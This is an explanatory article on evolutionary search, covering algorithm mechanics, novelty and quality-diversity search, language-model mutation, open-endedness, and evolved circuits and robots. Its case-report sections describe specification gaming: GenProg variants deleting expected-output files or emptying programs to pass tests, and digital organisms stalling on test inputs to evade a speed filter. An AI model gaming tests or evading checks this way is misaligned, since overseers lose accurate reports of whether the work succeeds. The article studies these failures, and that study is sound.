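# Evolutionary search for robots and weapons, and the risks of open-ended optimisation

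## How evolutionary search produces designs

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that designs things by repeated variation and selection. It holds a set of candidate designs, called the population, gives each candidate a score, and makes the next set from altered copies of the better ones. The user needs a way to measure which of two candidates is better, but doesn't need to know what a good design looks like. Engineers have used the method to design antennas, electronic circuits, robot bodies and the programs that steer them, and military researchers have tried it on missiles and air combat. It often produces something that scores well but that nobody wanted. Some researchers also want to build versions that keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely.

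Several people developed evolutionary search independently. Ingo Rechenberg, an engineer in Berlin, developed his evolution strategy in the 1960s by making small random changes to physical shapes in an air flow and keeping those that reduced drag. John Holland's genetic algorithm dates from 1975. According to Fleming and Purshouse, in *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*, it was originally intended for designing systems that learn and make decisions on their own, and engineers later adopted it as a general optimisation tool. In 1992 John Koza extended it from fixed-length strings to whole computer programs, under the name genetic programming. All of these methods are called evolutionary algorithms.

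### One generation by hand

The user first chooses an encoding, a way of writing any candidate design as a string of symbols that a computer can copy and alter. For a robot leg, the string might list lengths and joint angles. In neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, the string describes layers and connections. The computer fills the first population with random strings, normally between twenty and a hundred, and a fitness function scores each one. Selection then picks parents at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Crossover combines pieces of two parents, mutation makes small random changes to the result, and the children replace some or all of the old population. The cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

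Take strings of eight bits and let the fitness be the number of ones, so that the best possible string is 11111111. Suppose chance deals these four:

| String | Ones | Odds of becoming a parent, per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 01010011 | 4 | 4 in 13 |
| 11001110 | 5 | 5 in 13 |
| 00011000 | 2 | 2 in 13 |
| 10000100 | 2 | 2 in 13 |

The odds follow the traditional rule, roulette-wheel selection, which makes a string's chance of being picked proportional to its score. If the top two strings are picked and swap everything after the sixth bit, the children are 01010010, which scores 3, and 11001111, which scores 6. Crossover only moved ones between the strings, so the children have nine in total, as their parents did, but one child now scores higher than any string in the first population.

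However, all four strings in this population have a zero in the third place, so crossover alone can never produce 11111111. Only mutation can put a one in that place. A common setting flips each bit with a probability of about one percent, so most eight-bit children are unchanged. Suppose that this time the third bit of the weaker child flips, turning 01010010 into 01110010, which has a score of 4.

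The two children now replace the two lowest-scoring of the original four strings, which raises the average score from 3.25 to 4.75. Engineers use the term elitism for deliberately keeping the best old strings. In the next round, crossing the two children after the fourth bit would give 01111111, one bit short of perfect. Half of that string comes from a parent with a mediocre score, which is one reason practitioners try not to let a population shrink to copies of its best string. This happens easily in small populations. Fleming and Purshouse note that the roulette wheel is prone to drift, in which a population settles on one of several equally good solutions by chance. Tournaments between pairs of candidates are one alternative.

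### Why accumulated selection beats guessing

With a hundred bits instead of eight, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible strings. A machine that guessed a billion strings a second would take about forty trillion years, on average, to find the one with every bit set to 1. The simplest evolutionary algorithm finds that string in about a thousand evaluations.

That algorithm has one parent, one child and no crossover. It flips each bit of the parent with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and keeps the child if it scores at least as well. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives the average number of steps as e·n·ln n − 1.89n plus smaller terms, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 100, the first term is about 1,250 and the whole expression is about 1,070.

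When k zeros are left, the chance that a mutation flips exactly one of them and no other bit is at least k/(e·n), so the average wait for the next improvement is at most e·n/k evaluations. For n = 100, that limit is between five and six evaluations with fifty zeros left and about 270 with one left. Adding up the waits from the starting position to the last zero gives a total of order n ln n, as in the formula. The score never falls during the search, whereas random guessing starts afresh each time.

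All of this depends on partial credit. A string with sixty ones scores higher than one with fifty-nine, and it is closer to the target. If the perfect string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, the algorithm would have no more guidance than random guessing. Misleading scores can make the search slower than trying every string. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites artificial problems on which the one-parent algorithm needs on the order of n^n evaluations, while trying every string takes 2^n. This can happen if the score rises towards the exact opposite of the best string. Once the search reaches that opposite string, only a mutation that flips all n bits at once can improve it. Crossover helps with some hard problems. The paper cites one on which the one-parent algorithm's running time grows exponentially with n, while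 the running time of an algorithm that also uses crossover grows only as a power of n.

Real design problems fall between these extremes, and usually nobody knows where. Parts interact, so a longer leg may help only with a stronger motor. The search may reach a wide plateau, where no small change alters the score, or a local optimum, which is a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists elsewhere. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in reasonable time. Their example is the woven finger trap, where pulling tightens the grip and escaping starts with pushing the fingers further in. Evaluations can also be slow. Counting ones is almost instant, but at ten minutes per physics simulation, 1,070 evaluations take about a week.

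Engineers accept these drawbacks because other methods often require information that isn't available. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe "black box" problems, in which the designer can measure how well a candidate performs but has no formula whose slope would show how to improve it. Evolutionary algorithms can be used on these problems because they need only the measurement.

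### The score and the intention

In the bit-counting problem the string is itself the design, but in most other problems the two are separate, and the field distinguishes them with two terms from biology. The genotype is the encoded description, which mutation alters and children inherit. The phenotype is the resulting robot, circuit or behaviour, which the fitness function measures. In a direct encoding, each element of the genotype fixes one part of the phenotype, such as the length of one leg. An indirect encoding works more like a recipe, so altering one element can change all the legs at once, which makes regular, symmetrical designs easier to produce.

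The fitness function is a stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the experimenter's "ideal objective" from the "explicit incentives" that the algorithm applies. The ideal objective includes much that people rarely think to write down, such as not harming anyone, but selection acts only on the explicit incentives. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly.

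Specification gaming is the usual name for scoring well on the fitness function in a way that defeats the designer's intention. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace it to several sources. The designer may have left out a condition that seemed too obvious to state. Extra points for intermediate steps, which designers add to speed up learning, may be worth more than finishing the task. The simulator may have a bug, or the designer may have made a false assumption about the world without noticing. A system that acts outside a simulator might also interfere with the scoring itself. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, but the argument applies unchanged to evolution. Lehman et al., in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that researchers running evolutionary experiments often asked for something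 "far different from what they thought they were asking for".

Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms make the problem worse, because a very good optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a poor one would miss. Similarly, a short evolutionary run that finds no loopholes is weak evidence that a long one will find none, since the long run tries far more candidates. There is also no test that separates loopholes from inventions. The same kind of search produces both, and they differ only in whether the designer is pleased with the result. One such invention was a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal.

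### Searching for difference instead of progress

If following the score can lead a search astray, one remedy is to stop scoring progress at all. That is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley built by replacing the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. It rates a candidate x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

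ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is a measure of difference that the user has to supply. A simulated two-legged robot earns a high rating the first time it falls over in some new direction. After the simple ways of falling have run out, the remaining way to be different is to stay up for a while.

The main test used a robot in a maze with dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the ordinary version, fitness was closeness to the goal at the end of the run. Novelty search defined a candidate's behaviour as the place where it stopped, and favoured candidates that stopped somewhere new. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs and fitness-based search in 3, which was no better than the 4 produced by random selection. On the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search always succeeded, but fitness-based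 search took about three times as many evaluations. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar comparisons on other mazes. On the hardest one, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in none.

These mazes were designed to mislead, and the results don't show how common such problems are in engineering. The user also supplies knowledge by deciding which differences in behaviour count. Comparing where robots stop is convenient when the task is to reach a place. Still, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did as well when they described each behaviour by 200 positions along the route, which makes the space of possible behaviours vastly larger. Novelty search did much worse when the outer wall had a hole, because the robot could wander into the empty space outside and keep reaching new places indefinitely. It solved that maze in only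 5 of 100 runs, while fitness-based search solved it in 2 of 100.

Quality-diversity search uses the score again, but only to compare candidates of the same kind. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune. Suppose an engineer wants to find the fastest possible robot of each size. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The engineer picks the performance measure, here speed, and the features that define the kinds, here height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for tall and light robots, another for short and heavy ones, and so on.
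2. The computer generates some random genotypes, simulates the robots they describe, and files each robot in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two land in the same cell, the faster one stays.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the genotype in it.
4. It simulates the new robot and measures its speed, height and weight.
5. The new robot goes into the cell where it belongs if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise it disappears.
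6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

The result is a map of the fastest robot found at each combination of height and weight. Some cells stay empty because the combination is physically impossible or because the search never found it. A tall, slow robot survives until the search finds a faster one of the same height and weight, and its descendants may end up in different cells. A lineage can therefore pass through designs that an ordinary search would have discarded. Mouret and Clune report that, for this reason, MAP-Elites often also finds a better overall design than an ordinary search does, though they call their experiments preliminary.

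In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other evolving candidates. The fitness of a game-playing program, for example, might be its record against the rest of the population. As the others improve, earlier winners start to lose, so the standard changes without anyone having to define perfect play. The hope is that this starts an arms race in which both sides keep improving. In practice, Lehman and Stanley note, such races may settle into a mediocre stalemate, or cycle, with each strategy beating the last but losing to an earlier one. Sometimes one side gets so far ahead that the results no longer distinguish the other side's better members from its worse ones, and evolution stalls for lack of a usable score.

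### Language models in place of random mutation

Random changes work tolerably well on lists of numbers but badly on computer code. Making a robot's leg slightly longer changes its walk slightly, but altering one symbol in a program often stops it from running at all. This held genetic programming back for decades. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose the changes instead and kept the rest of the evolutionary loop the same. The model had learned from edits that programmers saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message about its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", it wrote a plausible edit.

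To compare the two kinds of mutation, Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns whether the sum is odd. A single mutation had to fix all the bugs. The success rate of conventional mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. A small language model with 300 million parameters could still fix all five. The test favoured the language model, because four of the bugs were misnamed variables, a kind of mistake common in programmers' edits. The main experiment is better evidence. Starting from one mediocre hand-written program and using MAP-Elites as the outer loop, the system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs for two-dimensional walking robots in a simulated world that was absent from the model's training data.

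*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) generalises the idea, using prompts to a language model to implement the evolutionary operators. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also uses language models to vary the algorithms it evolves.

A language model that edits code the way people do may also keep producing the code that people usually write. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to see what the mutations do by themselves. A language model altered a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then repeatedly altered the result, in chains of 300 steps. The main experiment covered 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Most changes were to details within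 a recurring template, such as replacing left with right. A conventional operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with another random branch, did not return to earlier structures to a comparable extent.

The programs in that study came from a tiny special-purpose language, and a working system would have a fitness function guiding the search. Even so, the result fits what designers already do. Lehman and colleagues used a quality-diversity archive from the start, and later systems have added similar mechanisms, such as automatically rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones.

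### What counts as open-ended

A search for the fastest robot ends when it stops finding faster ones. Open-ended search has no fixed final goal, and its designers want it to keep producing new kinds of results, as biological evolution has done for billions of years. Researchers disagree about exactly what that requires. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition, even for open-ended evolution alone.

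*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise of the widely discussed definitions of open-endedness. It calls a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Suppose an observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and predicts what it will produce at a later time T, with an error of size ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at t, later outputs always include some that are harder to predict, so that for every T there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance. It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction on average, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

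A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned that every dot is equally likely, later static is no harder to predict than current static. A television that switches at intervals to an arbitrary new channel fails the second condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo meets both conditions. Human players could study its earlier versions and improve their results against it, and it kept finding strategies that beat them.

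So does POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that have to cross them. Each new course is a small change from an old one, which keeps the sequence learnable. But courses can vary only in the ways that POET's encoding allows, and once the walkers can solve all of them, POET stops producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by attaching a time horizon to open-endedness, which they put at about a month for AdA, an agent that trains on billions of variants of simulated tasks. Lehman and colleagues call open-endedness weak if the system eventually stops producing new things, and strong if someone could come back after a million years and find it still producing more interesting things. In 2022 they knew of no algorithm that came close to the strong kind.

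Because the definition includes the observer, a system could stop being open-ended for human observers even as it kept running. This would happen if its products became too complicated for people to follow, because they would no longer be learnable.

An older definition from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software, requires new traits that are also adaptive, meaning that they help their bearers survive and reproduce. Lehman and Stanley accepted new forms of any kind. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition by Hughes and colleagues but also describes open-ended AI as working without an explicit goal. AlphaGo fits the Hughes definition but not this description, because it had the explicit goal of winning at Go.

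Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable forever without getting better at anything. They instead define the bit-equivalent of an average reward as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended, on their definition, if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. This rules out any environment with a finite set of actions, because picking the best of a thousand options, for example, never takes more than about ten bits of information.

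Their example of a qualifying environment has infinitely many switches, each with a fixed but unknown effect on the reward. The average switch lowers the reward, but roughly one in six raises it. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches at once and sees only their total effect, with some noise. There is always another good switch to find, and finding it requires new information.

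## Case reports of unexpected results

For decades, people who ran evolutionary searches shared their strangest results by word of mouth, in research groups and at conferences. Lehman et al. set out to publish these accounts. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which draw on the work of more than 50 researchers. They posted a first version in 2018 and published the journal version in 2020. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments.

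The collection has four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. In the second, the search exploited a bug, often in a physics simulator. The third holds legitimate designs that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible. The fourth holds results that resemble biology, such as a soft robot that crawls like an inchworm by using opposing muscles. Only the first three groups are based on the cause of the unexpected result. The first two are failures, while the third contains the kind of result engineers hope to get from the method.

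### Wrong scores

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, each with a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that turned its joints. The search varied the body and network together. For movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike motion, but the early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a rigid column topples about its base, its centre moves sideways by half the column's height, so a taller body scores higher without moving its joints. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

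Correcting a score can introduce a new loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some of the new creatures, which had a few large blocks on top of a long pole, seemed to jump almost ten times as high. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, up into the air.

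GenProg, a program-repair tool, evolves changes to faulty software and scores each changed program by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken suddenly received perfect scores. One variant had deleted the text files, and the comparison gave full marks when they were missing, so that variant and the rest of the population scored perfectly.

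Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, described several unexpected results in the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). The tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's repair, which output nothing, passed. A small web server had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg removed POST altogether, and the five existing tests still passed. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. Other variants slept forever, which let them avoid the processor-time limit meant to catch infinite loops. Some killed the command shell that had started them, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service sent a warning about spam. Weimer advises asking of every test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

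Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (programs that copy themselves) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted their copying speed to stay constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied faster than their ancestors everywhere else.

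This doesn't require a program to have any notion of a test. The filter deleted every fast copier except those that happened to stall on the test inputs, so only those could spread. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, but copying speeds kept rising. Programs could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy faster later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent as the programs ran, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

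### Faulty simulators

Sims also had trouble with swimming. His simulator advanced time in steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler fault in their simulator when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the search produced robots with only a few. The steps were then so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team had to raise the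 minimum size, add damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its time step.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing without any force on the pilot. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good for such a hard problem. An error that improved the scores by a few percent would have been easier to miss, and might have been found only when somebody built the system, which would have been one form of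 the reality gap.

Some cases belong under both headings. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the search found an arrangement that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman et al. classify this as a case of a wrong score, but the energy model served as both the score and the simulator.

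A further problem, separate from the three causes, comes from selecting for offspring that survive copying intact. It can arise even when the score and the simulator are both sound. In genetic programming, programs tend to swell over the generations with code that does nothing. Mutation and crossover usually damage a program, but if most of its code is junk, most random changes hit the junk, and its offspring keep their parent's score more often. The extra code slows down testing, and it also slows down the search because fewer changes alter what a program does. In one experiment, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve in the hope of better results, and it fell to zero.

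### Valid solutions that nobody expected

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg or motor. They used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of simulated gaits. In under two minutes, a damaged robot could find a gait in this collection that still worked. The algorithm sorted the gaits into a grid by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. One cell was for the fastest gait in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

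The gait satisfies the description and exploits no error in the physics, but it does depend on a scoring convention. The researchers ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position.

A solution's validity can also depend on its intended use. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms had no way to sense the end of the trail, so the best result the researchers expected was an overshoot of one step. One run produced a program that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman et al. present this as an elegant solution, which it is for that trail. A fixed count works only on trails of the same length, so an engineer who wanted a general trail follower would have considered it a failure.

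In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about GenProg repairs that delete features. In one experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP, a language for running websites, with a repair that also disabled the replacement of single characters in text. The team compared results for 12,000 past PHP requests from a web server, and the share that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le Goues and colleagues think such a repair may be acceptable when the hole is serious and no human operator is available.

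### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate circuit on a real chip, so simulator errors can't explain the result. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at will. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock and no external components. Each cell responds within five nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods tens of thousands of times longer than the response time of its parts, and many people thought it couldn't work.

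The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a corner of the chip, ten cells by ten. For each of the 50 candidates in a generation, a tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The fitness was

(1/10) · |k₁ · Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts)|,

where iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Thompson had to choose these constants carefully. When both were 1, slight measurement effects gave some credit to circuits that simply passed the input through to the output, and the search could not get away from them. He therefore calibrated the constants so that such circuits scored zero. An earlier score, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed completely.

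Each evaluation took five seconds and the whole run took two to three weeks. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and found that the working circuit used only 32 of them. Fixing some cells made the circuit worse even though they had no wired path to the output. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

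Lehman et al. describe this case more strongly than the original supports. They write that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploited the manufacturing quirks of one chip. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across a range of 10°C, the same range as during evolution. At 23.5°C and 43°C the output became unsteady for one of the two tones. In the 1996 paper he didn't try a second chip, but he moved the final population to another region of the same chip, where the best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. However, later tests found that the circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model.

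Evolved circuits on more recent chips also depend on the individual chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Some variation between chips is normal, but a simple oscillator that the team designed by hand ran on all four chips tested, at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. The comparison used only one evolved circuit, and its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz even on its own chip. Evolved hardware can also depend on its surroundings. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an evolved network of transistors that picked up and used radio waves from a nearby PC.

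Thompson's circuit solved the problem he set, but it would be a failure for a manufacturer because the score measured performance on one piece of silicon at roughly one temperature. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he wasn't certain this would work.

### How far the evidence goes

The cases are good evidence that such results can happen. Most of the accounts are first-hand, many cite earlier publications, and the mechanisms are specific enough for others to reproduce. Retelling is a weakness, though, as Thompson's case shows. He did not co-author the collection, and his result became exaggerated as others retold it.

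The collection is much weaker evidence of how often surprises occur. Its organisers asked for surprises, offered co-authorship for the best ones, and kept about a third of what they received. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The 90 submissions would imply a rate below one percent if they came from 10,000 experiments, or 30 percent if they came from 300. Lehman et al. conclude from the number and variety of the examples that surprise is common in the field. This may well be true, and they report that experienced researchers regard it as common knowledge, but a collection of this kind can't establish it. They suggest a survey of practitioners, which would still depend on self-reports.

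The record is also probably incomplete. Papers usually present the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts. More importantly, the collection can contain only exploits that somebody noticed. Krcah saw the falling poles because he watched his creatures as well as reading their scores, and Feldt's scores were implausibly good. Nobody would have reported an exploit that produced believable scores and ordinary-looking behaviour.

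Program repair is one area where researchers can count exploits, because they can run their tools on a fixed set of bugs. Smith, Barr and colleagues evaluated GenProg and a second tool on 998 bugs. They objected that earlier studies had judged repairs with the same tests that guided the search, which can't distinguish a correct repair from one that passes the tests but breaks something else. The same problem affects any attempt to count exploits, since an exploit can't be detected using the score it already satisfied. According to Le Goues and colleagues, researchers now also use tests that were not used in the search, large numbers of generated inputs, and comparison with the developer's own fix.

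### Creativity or oversight

Lehman et al. call evolution creative in the sense that it produces new and effective things. A sceptic can reply that "creativity" here just names the parts of the search space that the designer overlooked. The algorithm altered strings and kept the ones with high scores. Walking on the elbows was always a possible gait for the robot, and it would not have surprised a designer who had checked every gait. Lehman et al. themselves define surprise as a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience.

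The objection to the vocabulary is fair. The cases give no reason to credit the algorithm with imagination or a wish to cheat, and they don't show that evolution is "inherently creative", as Lehman et al. put it. But the objection doesn't make the results easier to foresee. Thompson knew which strings his search could produce, because he had defined what the 1,800 bits controlled. But he didn't know how each configuration would behave on the silicon, and the practical way to find out was to run it.

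The solutions a designer overlooks can also make up most of the search space. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. The textbook design connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead reached it by spinning in eccentric loops, and some backed into it while facing the dark. Analysis showed that the settings that produce spinning occupy an extremely large part of the search space, whereas the textbook design needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots. A designer who had only the textbook solution in mind would have considered a small part of the space being searched, and could not have written tests against behaviours they hadn't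 thought of. Sims, Krcah, Ofria and Feldt all found their loopholes only after the search had used them.

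## Experiments with evolved robots

The creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 existed only in a simulator and did not have to be buildable, but later researchers adopted similar encodings for robot bodies. The genotype was a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, that served as building instructions. According to *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots*, the computer began at a root node, which specified the first block of the body, and followed the arrows to add more blocks. Each node also specified its block's neurons, and each arrow specified where the new block went. An arrow could lead back to a node that the computer had already used, so one node could produce a row of similar segments.

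In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built robots from designs that had evolved in simulation. Their project, GOLEM, evolved simple bodies made of bars and linear actuators (rods that a motor lengthens and shortens), connected by joints and controlled by artificial neurons. Each machine's score was the distance it travelled. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* credits Lipson and Pollack with first showing that evolving body and controller together could lead to physical robots, though they built and tested only the final designs. *Toward Growing Robots* describes how a commercial 3D printer made the bodies, but people had to assemble the components, add the motors and program the robots. According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, the finished machines moved much like their simulated versions.

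### The reality gap

Such close agreement is not guaranteed. The reality gap is the loss of performance when somebody builds a design that evolved in simulation. It arises because simulators are often inaccurate about how objects interact, and selection makes it larger than the simulator's average error would suggest. A candidate's simulated score is

s(x) = r(x) + e(x),

where r(x) is the score it would get in the real world and e(x) is the simulator's error. A search that keeps high values of s keeps good designs, but it also keeps designs for which the error happens to be favourable. Suppose that a thousand candidates would all walk at 5 cm/s in reality, and that the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. On average, the best of the thousand will reach about 8.2 cm/s in simulation, and it will walk at 5 cm/s when somebody builds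 it.

One remedy is to add noise to the simulation. If friction, weight and motor strength vary from trial to trial, a design that depends on one exact value gets a poor average score. However, this only protects against errors in quantities the engineer thought to vary. Varying the friction doesn't help, for example, if the robot will operate in water and the simulator doesn't model water.

Another remedy is to let the robot learn after it is built, so that its controller adapts to the real body. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues did something similar when it was damaged and tried gaits from its simulated collection. The most direct remedy is to score every candidate in hardware, as Thompson did with his circuits. This is harder with robots because each new body has to be built, whereas a new circuit can easily be loaded onto a chip.

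### Evolution in hardware

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), a team from Zurich and Cambridge, used a robot arm to build the robots. The arm, which they called the "mother robot", picked up cubes, turned them and stuck them together with hot glue. The active cubes were 6 cm wide and contained a battery, a small computer and a motor that turned one face back and forth. The passive cubes were plain wood and 3 cm wide.

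The genotype had one to five genes, and each gene described one step of construction. It specified how to turn the structure built so far, which kind of cube to add, how to turn the new cube and where to glue it. For an active cube, it also set how far the motor swung and its timing relative to the other motors. The arm carried each finished robot to a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in four or eight seconds. The score was the distance divided by the time. Each of the five experiments ran for ten generations of ten robots, so the team evaluated 500 designs. The best robots in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and mutation and crossover produced the rest. The table gives the average speed of the best three robots.

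| Conditions | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Carpet, with fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam, with fixed motor settings and a starting population of earlier successes | 5.0 | 7.2 |

In the third experiment, mutation could change only the body, and speed still doubled. But each row is a single run, and several settings changed between rows, so the rows are hard to compare. The measurements were also noisy. Top scores rose and fell between generations even though the best robots survived unchanged.

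The arm's limitations affected what could evolve. It couldn't lift a robot with more than three active cubes, and each half-finished structure had to stand unsupported. Software rejected genotypes that broke such limits, including about 19 percent of mutants of one-gene robots and 55 percent of mutants of three-gene robots. In the first four experiments, one type of body took over the population. For the fifth, the team dropped the rule that structures stand unsupported and had a person steady the robots during construction. That run was still producing successful new bodies in its last generation.

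Brodbeck and colleagues describe the building and testing as free of human intervention. That description is fair for the first four experiments, in which about 96 percent of construction attempts succeeded. But people took every robot apart after its test and cleaned off the glue. In the fifth experiment, they also inspected the robots and disabled motors that might collide with other parts.

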